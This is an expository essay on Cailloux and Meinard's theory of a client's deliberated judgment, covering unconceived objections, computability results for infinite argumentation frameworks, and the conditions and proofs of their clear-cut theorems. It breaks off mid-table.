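An analyst who has searched for counter-arguments and found none may still have missed some, as a debate in the philosophy of science suggests. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), Kyle Stanford argued that scientists have typically failed to think of serious alternatives to their theories, even though the available evidence supported those alternatives equally well. Buonocore, Margoni and Pero (2023), in *Conceiving the Inconceivable*, summarise his conclusion that today's scientists are very unlikely to have exhausted the plausible alternatives,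 given that their predecessors failed to. Stanford calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives.

Moti Mizrahi, in *The Problem of Unconceived Objections*, applies the same reasoning to philosophy. Past philosophers typically failed to foresee serious objections to theories they had defended well, so present philosophers probably fail too, and people should probably not believe present philosophical theories. One example is the theory that knowledge is justified true belief, which most philosophers supposedly took for granted until Edmund Gettier published an objection in 1963. Another is William Alston's 1986 paper on the perception of God, in which he answers seven objections but misses at least two that a later critic raised.

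Mizrahi concludes that answering objections to a claim provides no support for it. The argument uses the analogy of an urn that contains one red ball and 100 blue ones. If someone draws a blue ball and replaces it with another blue ball, the chance of drawing the red one stays the same. Likewise, if there is always another objection, answering one doesn't make the claim more probable. But if someone draws 50 blue balls and keeps them, the chance that the next ball is red rises from 1 in 101 to 1 in 51, so the analogy works only if answering objections never reduces the number that remain.

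Mizrahi also poses a dilemma for theories that require a good arguer to answer objections. Requiring answers only to objections that someone has thought of seems arbitrary, but requiring answers to all the others as well means that no dispute can ever end. Choosing between the pragmatic and idealised readings of S* raises the same problem. A defender of the pragmatic reading can say that nobody has a duty to do the impossible, and that people can reopen a question when a new objection appears. Mizrahi replies that each side would still have good reason to suspend judgment in the meantime. Suspending judgment is a problem for a client who must choose a treatment this month, because putting off the decision about surgery means going without it for now.

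Critics have questioned whether the history supports such pessimism. In *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, Ruhmkorff discusses the objection that the scientific community may think of alternatives that individual scientists miss. He finds two replies to it inadequate and argues that Stanford hasn't shown that current theories probably have plausible unconceived rivals. The difference between individuals and communities also matters in practice, because an analyst who consults many people has better grounds for confidence than one who works alone. But Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation for the mixed record*, defends Stanford's argument against the charge that it is a distraction and holds that it reveals something important about science.

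Mizrahi has since used the two arguments together against Stanford. In *Historical Inductions, Unconceived Alternatives, and Unconceived Objections* (2016), Mizrahi argues that anyone who accepts the induction about science should accept the parallel one about philosophy. But scientific antirealism, which Stanford's argument is meant to support, is itself a philosophical theory, so it would not be worthy of belief either. Fabio Sterpetti defended Stanford in 2018, and Mizrahi replied in *An Absurd Consequence of Stanford's New Induction over the History of Science* that Sterpetti had misread the 2016 argument as a dilemma.

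The induction is weaker when applied to a client's decision. Mizrahi lists eight philosophical theories that met serious objections, but doesn't say how many theories met none. Philosophers have also spent decades attacking these theories, whereas few people will ever look for objections to a gardener's case for planting carrots. The number of unconceived objections probably depends on the subject.

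Even if every argument the client knows has an unconceived objection, the proposition may still belong to their idealised deliberated judgment, because there may be unconceived replies too, and S* may contain an argument that already includes them. In the surgery example, the objection s2 defeated s1, but s4 restored the proposition. Mizrahi's induction gives a reason to doubt that any argument now available is decisive, but it doesn't show whether a decisive argument exists.

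### What a failed search shows

A failed search can still be evidence. Let p be the probability, before the search, that no counter-argument exists, and let d be the probability that the search would find one if there were any. If the search finds nothing, Bayes' rule gives

P(none exists | nothing found) = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d)).

Suppose p is 50 per cent. After a thorough search, with d at 80 per cent, the probability that there is no counter-argument rises to about 83 per cent. After a poor search, with d at 10 per cent, it rises only to about 53 per cent. Someone persuaded by Mizrahi might start with p at 5 per cent. A counter-argument would then still be likely after the thorough search, because the probability that there is none would rise only to about 21 per cent.

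*The No Alternatives Argument* (Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger, 2014) proves a more general result about scientific theories. Under certain assumptions, scientists' failure to find an alternative to a theory makes it more probable that the theory fits all past and future observations. One is that having more alternatives doesn't make it easier to miss them all or make the existing theory more likely to be right. Another is that people aren't certain there are infinitely many alternatives, though they may think it possible. Mizrahi's urn example in effect treats infinitely many alternatives as certain, since the urn never runs out of blue balls.

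Dawid and colleagues don't count small variations, such as a different value for a parameter, as separate theories, so that the number of alternatives can be finite. An analyst has to do something similar with S*, because a single successful counter-argument may have infinitely many rewordings. The analyst should therefore ask whether there is a new kind of objection.

A search may also fail because the problem was too hard for the people searching. Dawid and colleagues show that the failure can confirm this explanation more strongly than it confirms the theory. Suppose an analyst uses the figures above, again sets p at 50 per cent, and thinks the search was equally likely to be thorough or poor. Finding nothing raises the probability that there is no counter-argument to about 65 per cent, but also the probability that the search was poor to about 61 per cent.

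The original proof assumes that the number of alternatives is independent of how hard the problem is. This would often be false for a client's decision, since a complicated decision probably has more objections and more that are hard to find. *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (2014) proves a version of the theorem without this assumption.

van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] no alternatives argument*, objects that the proof can't convince an empiricist who doesn't already accept that a theory can gain support without empirical evidence. The objection matters less to an analyst. Dawid and colleagues reason from the failed search to the number of alternatives, and from there to the theory's success. The analyst needs only the first step, because the question is whether a counter-argument exists.

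The harder problem is finding a reasonable value for p or d. Dawid and colleagues suggest using the record of similar theories to estimate how many alternatives there are, but they concede that philosophical theories have no record of empirical testing. Analysts could keep a record of how often new objections overturned their advice. Without something like that, they can say a thorough search has made a counter-argument less likely, but not by how much.

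### Can a computer decide what is justifiable?

Even a computer that could predict the client's reaction to any two arguments might be unable to work out the deliberated judgment if S* is infinite. Logicians have studied a closely related problem for Dung's argumentation frameworks, in which arguments attack each other. If "attacks" means "trumps in at least one perspective", a decisive argument corresponds to one that no argument attacks.

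Andrews and San Mauro (2025), in *Complexity in finitary argumentation (extended version)*, give an example in which it is easy to check whether one argument attacks another, but no method can tell for every argument whether it has an attacker. The example uses the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a given computer program will ever stop running. No method can do this correctly for every program. Argument n attacks argument m exactly when program m stops at step n, which a computer can check by running program m for n steps. But argument m has an attacker exactly when program m ever stops, so a method for finding all the arguments without attackers would solve the halting problem.

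This also applies to S* if the client's reactions could have the same pattern, and nothing in Cailloux and Meinard's basic definitions prevents that. A computer can confirm that an argument isn't decisive by going through possible counter-arguments until it finds one that works. But the search never ends if the argument is decisive, and no other method works in every case.

Deciding whether a proposition is justifiable can be harder still. For example, a program might print a line from time to time. For each step k there is an argument s_k for the proposition t, which can be countered only if the program prints a line at or after step k. If the program prints a last line, every later argument for t is decisive, so t is justifiable. If it keeps printing forever, every argument for t has a counter-argument, so t isn't justifiable. Someone watching the output could never confirm either answer,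 because a long silence might end and the latest line might be the last. The surgery client can't confirm either answer either when the available arguments keep changing the verdict.

A computer can still make guesses that improve in a limited sense. It can follow the first argument for t that has survived so far, guessing "justifiable" while that argument survives and "not justifiable" whenever it has to move on to another. If t is justifiable, the computer eventually settles on "justifiable". If t isn't, the computer keeps returning to "not justifiable", but it may keep returning to "justifiable" too. Andrews and San Mauro describe procedures of this kind for several problems about infinite frameworks. They think a reasoner can hope for little more, because at any finite time it has seen only a finite part of the framework.

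The problem becomes easier if a computer can produce a finite list of all the attackers of any given argument. It can then tell whether an argument is decisive by checking whether its list is empty. But Xu and Luo (2026) prove in *Complexity of Grounded Semantics and Preferred Semantics in Finitary Argumentation Frameworks* that no general method can decide whether such a framework contains any argument without attackers. A computer can confirm that such an argument exists by finding it, but it can't always confirm that none exists.

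Xu and Luo's proof needs a small change before it applies to deliberated judgments, because it uses arguments that attack themselves and Cailloux and Meinard don't allow an argument to trump itself. Xu and Luo arrange the arguments in pairs. The second argument in each pair attacks itself and the first, but if a given program stops, the second arguments in later pairs attack only themselves. These self-attacks can be removed if only the first arguments support the proposition t. Then t is justifiable exactly when the program stops.

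The table shows what a computer could establish in general. It assumes that the computer can also tell which arguments support t.

| What the computer can work out | Whether an argument is decisive | Whether t is justifiable |
|---|---|---|
| Every reaction to a finite, known S* | It can decide | It can decide |
| The full, finite list of arguments that ever trump a given argument | It can decide | It can confirm only a yes |
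| Whether one given argument ever trumps another | It can confirm only a no | It can't confirm either answer |

The last row stays the same if the computer can confirm that one argument trumps another but can never confirm that it doesn't. An analyst is closer to this position, because the client might accept a counter-argument in some perspective they haven't been in yet.

In *On the Complexity of the Grounded Semantics for Infinite Argumentation Frameworks*, Andrews and San Mauro (2025) study the grounded extension, the set of arguments a cautious reasoner would accept in Dung's theory. The set is built in steps, starting with the arguments that have no attackers. If there are n arguments, this takes at most n steps. In an infinite framework it can take infinitely many, because an argument may have infinitely many attackers, each defeated at a later step than the one before, and it can't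 enter the set until all of them are defeated.

Andrews and San Mauro prove that membership of the grounded extension is "Π¹₁-complete" when a computer can check any single attack. To show how hard this is, they build frameworks from trees that can have infinitely many branches at every point. A certain argument belongs to the grounded extension exactly when its tree has no infinite path. No sequence of computed guesses settles such questions, even in the limited sense described above. Decisive arguments avoid this difficulty because they correspond only to the arguments accepted at the first step. The deliberated judgment is therefore easier to compute because Cailloux and Meinard don't let one argument defend another.

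All these results concern general methods, so a particular client's question may still have an easy answer. Nobody has shown that real people's reactions encode the halting problem, and nobody could present a person with infinitely many arguments to find out. On the pragmatic reading, S* may well be finite, and then the results about infinite frameworks don't apply. The analyst's problem in that case is an incomplete list of arguments, which more computing power can fix only if it helps find the missing ones.

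## When do all the arguments together settle the matter?

A client who could consider every argument in S* might still find a proposition neither justifiable nor untenable. Cailloux and Meinard give four conditions that prevent this. Their Theorem 1 states that any decision situation that meets all four is clear-cut, meaning that every proposition is either justifiable or untenable. It also states that an analyst can then check a model of the client's judgment by asking the client questions.

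A clear-cut situation may still leave the client with more than one answer. For example, the person with two conflicting weather forecasts meets all four conditions because neither forecast trumps the other, and both predictions are justifiable.

### The four conditions

One condition uses replacement. An argument s replaces an argument s1 if s supports every proposition s1 supports and trumps every argument s1 trumps. Unless qualified, "trumps" means "trumps in at least one perspective".

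| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Answerability | If s′ trumps s in some perspectives but not in all, some argument trumps s′ |
| Closure under reinstatement | If a decisive argument always trumps s2, and s2 trumps s1, then s1 has a replacement that s2 doesn't trump and that has no new counter-arguments |
| Bounded width | No argument has infinitely many counter-arguments that trump it |
| Bounded length | There is no infinite chain of arguments linked by trumping |

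A proposition can be left undecided if just one of these conditions fails. Suppose a client is thinking of buying a house. The only argument for buying it is that it's close to work, and the only objection is that the street is noisy. After a bad night the client thinks the objection defeats the argument, but on other days they don't. Nothing answers the objection, so answerability fails. The proposition "I should buy the house" is neither justifiable nor untenable, as with the client who wavered over surgery.

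Answerability allows a client to waver over an objection only if there is an argument against that objection. No argument trumps a decisive argument, so for each other argument, a decisive argument must either always trump it or never trump it.

Closure under reinstatement concerns repaired arguments. If a client accepts a decisive reply to an objection, Cailloux and Meinard find it natural to assume that the client will also accept a version of the original argument that includes the reply. Some clients may refuse, and they may have good reasons. Prakken, in *Intuitions and the Modelling of Defeasible Reasoning*, discusses an example from the philosopher John Horty about a man named Jeff, who has just joined department X at Microsoft:

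- A: Microsoft employees tend to be millionaires, so Jeff is a millionaire.
- B: New Microsoft employees tend to have less than half a million, so Jeff isn't a millionaire.
- C: New employees in department X tend to have at least half a million, so Jeff has at least that much.

C defeats B, but having half a million doesn't make Jeff a millionaire. So a client could reject a repaired version of A that mentions C and insist that B still defeats it. If C is decisive and there are no other arguments, "Jeff is a millionaire" is undecided, because neither the arguments for it nor B, the only objection to them, is decisive.

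Horty concluded that this pattern of reasoning is invalid. Prakken agrees that the generalisation about Microsoft employees shouldn't be applied to Jeff, but thinks the example leaves out an argument. Jeff is new, and new employees are untypical, so the generalisation is no guide to his wealth. C doesn't affect this argument. If the client thinks this argument always defeats both A and the repaired version, and nothing trumps it, the proposition becomes untenable. Closure can then hold too, as long as the client rejects the repaired argument because Jeff is untypical and no longer because of B.

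The repair seems to work in another of Prakken's examples. John testifies that a suspect stabbed the victim. Bob, who is more credible than John, testifies that the suspect didn't kill the victim. Al, who is more credible than Bob, testifies that the suspect did. Prakken finds it quite reasonable to accept John's testimony, since only Bob's counts against it and Al's overrules Bob's. So whether closure is plausible depends on the subject.

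For bounded width, suppose the argument for buying the house is its low price, and for every future year there is a separate objection that the river will flood that year. Each objection has a decisive reply about that year's flood defences. Closure supplies versions of the argument that answer the objections for any finite list of years, but infinitely many other years remain. No version of the argument is decisive, and no objection is either, so the proposition is undecided.

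Bounded length can fail when arguments trump one another in a cycle. A surveyor reports that the roof is sound and adds that the neighbour's word is worthless. A builder replies that the surveyor never went up the ladder. The neighbour says that the builder only wants to sell a new roof. If the client accepts each attack in every perspective, the builder's argument trumps the surveyor's, the neighbour's trumps the builder's, and the surveyor's trumps the neighbour's. With no other arguments to consider, the client has no decisive argument, and "the roof is sound" is undecided.

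It can also fail because of an endless regress. One expert vouches for the foundations, another discredits that expert, a third discredits the second, and so on forever. If s(n) is the nth argument, then s(n+1) trumps s(n) for every n, so again no argument is decisive.

### The direction of the chain

The wording of the length condition contains a slip. Cailloux and Meinard define an infinite chain as a sequence in which each argument trumps the next, so s(i) trumps s(i+1) for every i. In the regress of experts, each argument trumps the previous one. A chain that starts at s(5) therefore goes to s(4), then s(3), and ends at the first expert's argument, which trumps none of the others. The regress contains no infinite chain in the printed sense.

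It also satisfies the other three conditions. The client's verdicts never vary, each argument has only one counter-argument, and closure holds trivially because there are no decisive arguments. Yet the proposition about the foundations is undecided, so Theorem 1 is false as printed. Cailloux and Meinard give the condition in the same order in the journal.

Cailloux and Meinard need the condition that no infinite sequence exists in which s(n+1) trumps s(n) for every n. Dung uses the same condition, with attacks in place of trumping, and calls frameworks that satisfy it "well-founded". The order matters, because reversing all the attacks in a well-founded framework can make it no longer well-founded. *Automata for Infinite Argumentation Structures* (2018) points this out for one infinite example. Cailloux and Meinard's proof works backwards from an argument to the arguments that trump it, so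 it relies on the corrected version of the condition.

The printed condition excludes a harmless pattern instead. If s(0) trumps s(1), s(1) trumps s(2), and so on, and these are all the counter-arguments, then s(0) is decisive. Under the other conditions, s(0) always trumps s(1), so s(2) has a decisive replacement. That replacement always trumps s(3), and the same reasoning settles every later argument.

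### Why the conditions are sufficient

The main step in the proof is to repair an argument until nothing trumps it. One of Cailloux and Meinard's examples shows how this works. A politician is deciding whether to propose more spending on biodiversity, enough to rank it above foreign relations in the state budget. The argument for the proposal, s, is that a large survey of citizens' priorities suggests voters would support it. There are two objections, each with a reply:

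- c1: the survey's measure is much cruder than standard economic valuations.
- r1: people seldom make decisions about biodiversity, so their preferences are probably rough, and very precise figures would be misleading.
- c2: putting a value on biodiversity in general is too abstract to mean much.
- r2: abstract ideas like biodiversity influence many people's decisions.

Suppose r1 and r2 are decisive and always trump the objections they answer. By closure, s has a replacement that c1 doesn't trump, such as s with r1 added. Only c2 can trump this version. By closure again, there is another replacement that contains both replies and has no counter-arguments left. This second replacement is decisive and still supports the proposal.

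The general proof, with the corrected length condition, has four steps.

1. By answerability, if a decisive argument ever trumps another argument, it always does.

2. Call an argument "defended" if decisive arguments trump all its counter-arguments. By bounded width, it has only finitely many, say m. Closure gives a replacement without one of them and without any new ones. The remaining counter-arguments still have decisive replies, so the process can continue. After at most m replacements, nothing trumps the result. Every defended argument therefore has a decisive replacement.

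3. Suppose that no decisive argument trumps s. Then s is defended. If it weren't, some s′ would trump s while no decisive argument trumped s′. This s′ couldn't be defended, because by step 2 it would have a decisive replacement, which would trump s. So some s″ would trump s′, again with no decisive argument against it, and s″ couldn't be defended either. Repeating this would produce an endless regress, which contradicts the length condition.

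4. Take any proposition t in the topic. If t has a supporting argument that no decisive argument trumps, that argument is defended and so has a decisive replacement. The replacement also supports t, which makes t justifiable. If t has no such supporting argument, a decisive argument always trumps each argument for t, and t is untenable.

### Agreement with the grounded extension

Under these conditions, the deliberated judgment contains exactly the propositions that a cautious reasoner would accept in Dung's theory. If "attacks" again means "trumps in at least one perspective", the first round of building Dung's grounded extension admits exactly the decisive arguments. The second round also admits every argument whose attackers are each attacked by a decisive argument, so it admits the defended arguments.

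By step 3, which corresponds to Cailloux and Meinard's Lemma 3, this includes every argument that no decisive argument trumps. A decisive argument attacks each of the others, so they can never enter, and the construction stops after at most two rounds. By step 2, which corresponds to their Lemma 1, each argument in the grounded extension has a decisive replacement. So some argument in the grounded extension supports a proposition exactly when that proposition is justifiable, even though the extension may contain arguments that aren't decisive.

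Two rounds is unusually few. Suppose s5 attacks s4, s4 attacks s3, s3 attacks s2 and s2 attacks s1. Dung's construction admits s5 in the first round, s3 in the second and s1 in the third, and a longer chain would take more rounds. Closure shortens the process by adding a decisive version of s3. This version enters in the first round and attacks s2, so s1 can enter in the second.

Without closure, the construction may need infinitely many rounds. Dung calls a framework "finitary" if each argument has finitely many attackers, which is the same as bounded width, and notes that such a framework needs at most one round for each natural number. Andrews and San Mauro reproduce an example by Baumann and Spanring in which some arguments have infinitely many attackers and the construction needs an infinite series of rounds followed by another infinite series. Andrews and San Mauro also prove that for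 frameworks with countably many arguments, the number of rounds can be any countable ordinal. Ordinals are numbers that continue the counting past infinity.

Dung also proves that in a well-founded framework the grounded extension attacks every argument outside it, so the corrected length condition alone ensures that Dung's method gives every argument a status. The other three conditions are needed because Cailloux and Meinard require a single argument to withstand every objection and distinguish objections that always succeed from those that succeed only sometimes. The two approaches can differ when the conditions fail, as the earlier cases show. The deliberated judgment leaves the proposition undecided in all five cases.

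| Case | Condition that fails | What the grounded extension contains |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy street | Answerability | The objection, but no argument for buying |
| Jeff's wealth | Closure under reinstatement | The argument that Jeff is a millionaire |
| Yearly floods | Bounded width | The argument for buying |
| Sound roof | Bounded length (cycle) | Nothing |
| Discredited experts | Bounded length (regress) | Nothing |

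Neither approach is better in every case. Dung's method seems right about the floods, since every objection has a good reply. It seems wrong about Jeff, and it treats an objection as a complete success even though the objection works only after a bad night. A defender of Dung could reply that the last two results come from a poor choice of arguments and attacks. Prakken takes this view of Jeff's case.

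### Why the conditions are "heroic"

Cailloux and Meinard call the conditions of Theorem 1 "quite heroic" and don't expect real decisions to meet them. The conditions apply to all of S*, including arguments the analyst has never seen and arguments nobody would think worth stating.

Bounded width is an obvious problem. If S* contains every English sentence, an argument with one successful objection is likely to have infinitely many, because most rewordings of the objection will succeed too.

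Bounded length is doubtful for a different reason. A few ambiguous or badly worded arguments could lead a client to say that each trumps the next in a circle. Cailloux and Meinard think this is unlikely for clear arguments, since theorists commonly assume that strict preferences have no cycles either. They add that this claim needs empirical support. The conditions of Theorem 1 apply to unclear arguments too, so a single circle anywhere in S* violates them, even if it is unrelated to the proposition in question.

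In the biodiversity example, the analyst works with eight arguments: the original one, two objections, two replies and three repaired versions. To apply Theorem 1, the analyst assumes that no argument outside this list trumps any argument on it or supports the proposal. Cailloux and Meinard call this assumption clearly unrealistic, because a reworded c1 would also defeat s.

### Clear and covering sets

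Theorem 2 avoids most of these difficulties by applying similar conditions to a chosen subset of S*, which Cailloux and Meinard call Sγ. There can be any number of arguments outside Sγ, however confused, as long as Sγ makes them unnecessary.

An argument in Sγ is "resistant" if no decisive argument in Sγ trumps it. An argument s is unnecessary if at least one of these is true:

- some resistant argument in Sγ trumps s;
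- the resistant arguments in Sγ can do the work of s, because between them they support every proposition that s supports and trump every argument in Sγ that s trumps.

Sγ is covering if every argument outside it is unnecessary. It is clear and covering if it also meets the four conditions in the last column of this table.

| Condition | In Theorem 1, for S* | In Theorem 2, for Sγ |
|---|---|---|
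| Answerability | Applies to every argument that trumps another | Applies only when the argument that does the trumping is in Sγ |
| Closure under reinstatement | Replacements for arguments in S* exist somewhere in S* | Replacements for arguments in Sγ exist in Sγ, and avoid every objection that a given decisive argument in Sγ always trumps |
| Width | Each argument has finitely many counter-arguments | If decisive arguments in Sγ answer every objection to an argument in Sγ, at most j of them are enough to do so |
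| Length | There is no infinite chain | Nobody can take more than k steps back through Sγ |

A step back goes from one argument in Sγ to another in Sγ that trumps either the first argument or one of its counter-arguments. That counter-argument may lie outside Sγ. Because each step starts and ends in Sγ, a cycle of arguments that all lie outside Sγ is harmless.

The new width condition limits the number of replies an argument needs, not the number of objections it faces. In the flood example, suppose the client also accepts a general reply, r, that the defences will hold every year. Suppose too that r and a repaired argument containing it are both decisive, and that r always trumps all the yearly objections. Then the original argument, r and the repaired argument form a clear and covering set. There are infinitely many objections, but one reply defeats them all, so j = 1. Most rewordings of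 an objection need no extra reply either, since a reply that defeats an objection will usually defeat it in other words too.

Likewise, the eight arguments about biodiversity could be clear and covering even though S* contains endless variants of c1 and c2. Defending s takes two replies, so j = 2. The longest route back goes from s to an objection and then to its reply, so k = 2. But the set is covering only if r1 and r2 also defeat the variants, and any new objection of a different kind is answered by one of the eight.

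### What Theorem 2 proves

By Theorem 2, the decision situation is clear-cut if S* has a clear and covering subset. As in Theorem 1, the analyst can then test a model of the client's judgment, but needs to consider only the objections in Sγ.

The proof follows the same plan as before, except that it must also handle objections from outside Sγ. Suppose s is a resistant argument in Sγ but isn't defended by decisive arguments in Sγ. Then some objection c trumps s, and no decisive argument in Sγ trumps c. By the covering condition, either a resistant argument in Sγ trumps c or, if none does, one of the resistant arguments can replace c and trumps s. In either case, let s* be that argument.

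Either way, s* is one step back from s. If s* were defended, closure would turn it into a decisive argument in Sγ that trumps c or s, and no such argument exists. So s* isn't defended, and the same reasoning applies to it, then to the argument one step behind it, and so on. After k + 1 steps this contradicts the length condition, so every resistant argument in Sγ is defended. By the width condition, each one needs at most j replies, so at most j repairs give a decisive replacement in Sγ.

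It follows that for every argument in S*, either some decisive argument in Sγ always trumps it, or the decisive arguments in Sγ support everything it supports. So each proposition is either untenable or justifiable, as in step 4 of the earlier proof.

Cailloux and Meinard present Theorem 2 as a generalisation of Theorem 1, saying that the whole of S* can serve as Sγ when the conditions of Theorem 1 hold. This overlooks that Theorem 1 requires each argument to have finitely many counter-arguments, while Theorem 2 requires one number j that works for all of Sγ. Suppose S* contains an argument with one counter-argument, another with two, another with three, and so on without end, and every counter-argument needs its own reply. Each argument has finitely many counter-arguments, but no single j is large enough for all of them. Similarly, S* can contain chains of every finite length without containing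 an infinite one, and then no single k is large enough.

The gap has little effect on the results. The direct proof of Theorem 1 doesn't use common bounds, and the proof of Theorem 2 would still work if "at most j replies" became "finitely many replies" and "at most k steps back" became "no endless series of steps back". The common bound on length does help in one way, by ruling out infinite chains through Sγ in both directions. Theorem 2 is therefore correct as printed, despite the slip in Theorem 1.

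In a footnote, Cailloux and Meinard apply Theorem 2 to new discoveries. Suppose an analyst has based a recommendation on a clear and covering set, and researchers then add new arguments to S*. If the old set is still clear and covering for the enlarged S*, the deliberated judgment hasn't changed and the analyst doesn't need to repeat the test. The earlier surgery example failed this condition because the new argument, that the auditors had examined the wrong year, defeated the best argument for surgery, and no argument on the old list countered it.

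### Does the covering condition assume the answer?

How much Theorem 2 explains depends on how much its conditions assume. Cailloux and Meinard address this with Theorem 5, which states that a set of arguments contains a clear and covering subset exactly when the set is "efficient", meaning that its decisive arguments are enough to settle the topic. Those arguments must support every justifiable proposition and always trump every argument for any other proposition.

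Half of this follows from the proof of Theorem 2. A clear and covering set contains enough decisive arguments to settle the topic, and adding more arguments doesn't remove them.

For the other half, we start with an efficient set and keep only the decisive arguments needed to support the justifiable propositions and defeat the arguments for the others. Nothing trumps any of these arguments, so they need no replies or repairs, and there are no steps back to count. All other arguments are unnecessary, because the set contains a decisive counter-argument to any argument for an untenable proposition, and any other argument supports only propositions that the set already supports. In the flood example, the repaired argument with the general reply could form a clear and covering set on its own.

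This half of the proof has a gap, because it doesn't check answerability. Suppose a client has two arguments for buying the house:

- s: it's the only house the client can afford, with or without a garden.
- x: it has a garden.

Suppose s is decisive, and the client thinks on some days but not others that s makes x irrelevant. The topic is settled, since s makes the purchase justifiable. But s can't belong to a clear and covering set, because it trumps x only sometimes and nothing trumps s. No set without s is covering either, because the empty set doesn't support the purchase and the set containing only x can't replace or defeat s. Theorem 5 therefore needs the extra assumption that each chosen decisive argument either always or never trumps any given other argument. Theorem 1's answerability condition would guarantee this.

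Under that assumption, Theorem 5 implies that the whole of S* is efficient exactly when the situation is clear-cut. So saying that S* has a clear and covering subset amounts to saying that the arguments settle the topic. Someone who doubts that they do has no reason to grant that such a subset exists.

Restating a theory in an equivalent form can still be useful. In *What are axiomatizations good for?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2019) discuss theorems that show a decision rule to be equivalent to a list of conditions. They point out that a theory fits the data equally well however it is stated, but that such a theorem can help people see what they are accepting. For example, many people find it odd to describe choices as maximising a utility function, but readily agree that preferences should be complete and transitive. Learning that the two are equivalent may change their view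 of utility. Gilboa and colleagues have in mind conditions on data that could be observed, at least in principle.

By that standard, the covering condition does poorly. To know that Sγ is covering, the analyst would have to know that it can defeat or replace every argument outside it, including ones nobody has thought of. This is hardly easier to judge than whether the topic is settled.

The condition is more informative when an analyst applies it to a particular set. The analyst can begin with ordinary arguments, objections and replies, without knowing in advance which arguments in Sγ are decisive. This is possible because an outside argument is unnecessary if a resistant argument trumps it in one perspective. The proof then shows that some decisive argument in Sγ always trumps the outside argument or that decisive arguments can take its place. A critic can challenge the claim by looking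 for an objection that nothing in the set seems to answer.

Theorem 1 assumes less about the result than Theorem 2 does. Its conditions describe how the client reacts to arguments and how the arguments are connected, and a situation can be clear-cut without meeting them. For instance, the flood example with the general reply breaks the bounded width condition. Theorem 1 therefore gives a better explanation of why arguments might settle a topic, but it applies to few real decisions, if any. Theorem 2 applies to almost every clear-cut situation because its conditions are close to its conclusion.

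Cailloux's later definition, which uses sequences of arguments, allows for unsettled questions without a separate category of undecided propositions. An argument is decisive for an option if the person chooses that option whenever the argument is one of the last two they have heard, whatever came before. If no argument is decisive for a person, they have no deliberated preference. For example, someone who always agrees with the latest speaker has none, because the next speaker can always change their mind. A deliberated preference for "no preference" is different, because it requires a decisive argument for favouring neither option.

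## How could an analyst test a claim about someone's deliberated judgment?

An analyst who says that a proposition belongs to a client's deliberated judgment is making a claim about how the client would react to arguments they may never have heard, in moods they may never have been in. Cailloux and Meinard still want to test such claims, and they accept only the client's answers to questions as evidence.

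### Models and the vegetable garden

The analyst starts by writing down a model, η, with two lists. One list gives the arguments that support each proposition, and the other gives the arguments that defeat other arguments. T_η is the set of propositions with at least one supporting argument in the model. The model is valid if T_η = T_i, where T_i is the set of propositions in the client's deliberated judgment.

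A valid model can leave out most of what the client thinks. Cailloux and Meinard want it to get the deliberated judgment right, but they don't think an analyst could record the client's opinions about every argument. Two analysts could therefore use different arguments and both have valid models of the same client.

Their first example is the gardener who is choosing between carrots, lettuce and pumpkins. Cailloux and Meinard give no figures, so the following scores and the names of the two criteria are invented:

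| | Taste | Ease of growing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrots | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Lettuce | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Pumpkins | 7 | 3 | 10 |

The analyst believes that the gardener is ready to rank the vegetables by their total scores, and writes each comparison as an argument in words. The first argument is that carrots are a better choice than lettuce because carrots score 8 and 6, a total of 14, while lettuce scores 5 and 7, a total of 12. Two similar arguments rank carrots above pumpkins and lettuce above pumpkins. T_η therefore contains three of the topic's nine propositions. The analyst sees no need for counter-arguments, so the model's second list is empty.

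The analyst can't directly check whether this model is valid. Each of the gardener's answers comes from a single perspective, so to observe that one argument always or never trumps another, the analyst would have to take the gardener through every perspective they could have. Cailloux and Meinard remark that a client who could go through them all would already know all the arguments and have put them together successfully, and would probably not need an analyst.

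An analyst can repeat a question many times and still miss an objection the person would accept. Suppose the gardener would accept an objection in one perspective out of twenty, and is in a randomly chosen perspective at each interview. The chance of missing the objection in all ten of ten interviews is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. The chance would probably be higher in real interviews, because people remember their earlier answers and try to be consistent.

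### Operational validity

Cailloux and Meinard therefore propose a second standard, which refers only to reactions that an analyst could observe. To "accept" an objection or a reply here means to think that it trumps its target, and to "reject" it means to think that it doesn't. A model is operationally valid if it meets three conditions:

1. Whenever the model uses an argument to support a proposition, the client agrees that the argument supports it.
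2. For every objection in S* to such an argument, either the client rejects the objection in at least one perspective, or the model contains a reply that the client accepts in at least one perspective.
3. Whenever the model doesn't support a proposition, it contains a counter-argument to every argument in S* that the client regards as supporting that proposition, and the client accepts the counter-argument in at least one perspective.

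In a clear-cut situation, where every proposition is either justifiable or untenable, an operationally valid model is also valid. The proof has two halves.

First, take a proposition t that the model supports with an argument s. The client agrees that s supports t, by condition 1. If t were not justifiable, it would be untenable, and some decisive argument c would always trump s. The client would then never reject c, so condition 2 would require a reply that trumps c at least once. This is a contradiction, because nothing ever trumps a decisive argument, so t must be justifiable.

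Second, take a proposition t that the model doesn't support. If t were justifiable, a decisive argument would support it, and condition 3 would require a counter-argument that trumps that argument at least once. That is impossible too, so t isn't justifiable. The model therefore supports exactly the justifiable propositions.

Conditions 2 and 3 require only one acceptance because even one shows that an argument isn't decisive. The client therefore doesn't have to keep the same perspective throughout the interview, and an acceptance on Monday still counts on Tuesday, whatever the client thinks by then.

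Every clear-cut situation has at least one operationally valid model for the analyst to find. One such model uses a decisive argument for each justifiable proposition and a decisive counter-argument to each argument for an untenable one, but the analyst doesn't know which arguments are decisive.

The result fails without the assumption that the situation is clear-cut, although only the first half of the proof uses it. For example, the client who is thinking of buying a house close to work accepts the objection about the noisy street only after a bad night. A model that supports buying the house meets condition 2 because the client rejects the objection on other days. A model that doesn't support buying, and lists the noise as a counter-argument, meets condition 3 because the client accepts the objection after a bad night. Both models are operationally valid, although they contradict each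 other. Only the second is valid, because the client's deliberated judgment doesn't include buying the house.

### Which answers count against a model

Cailloux and Meinard's verbal explanation of condition 2 is stricter than their formula. The explanation requires a reply whenever an objection trumps one of the model's arguments, and they normally use "trumps" to mean "trumps in at least one perspective". The formula requires a reply only if the client never rejects the objection. The proof works for both versions, but an answer can show different things under each.

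| Condition | Answer that confirms one case | Answer that refutes the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The argument supports the proposition | The argument doesn't support it |
| 2, as a formula | The objection fails, or the model's reply defeats it | None |
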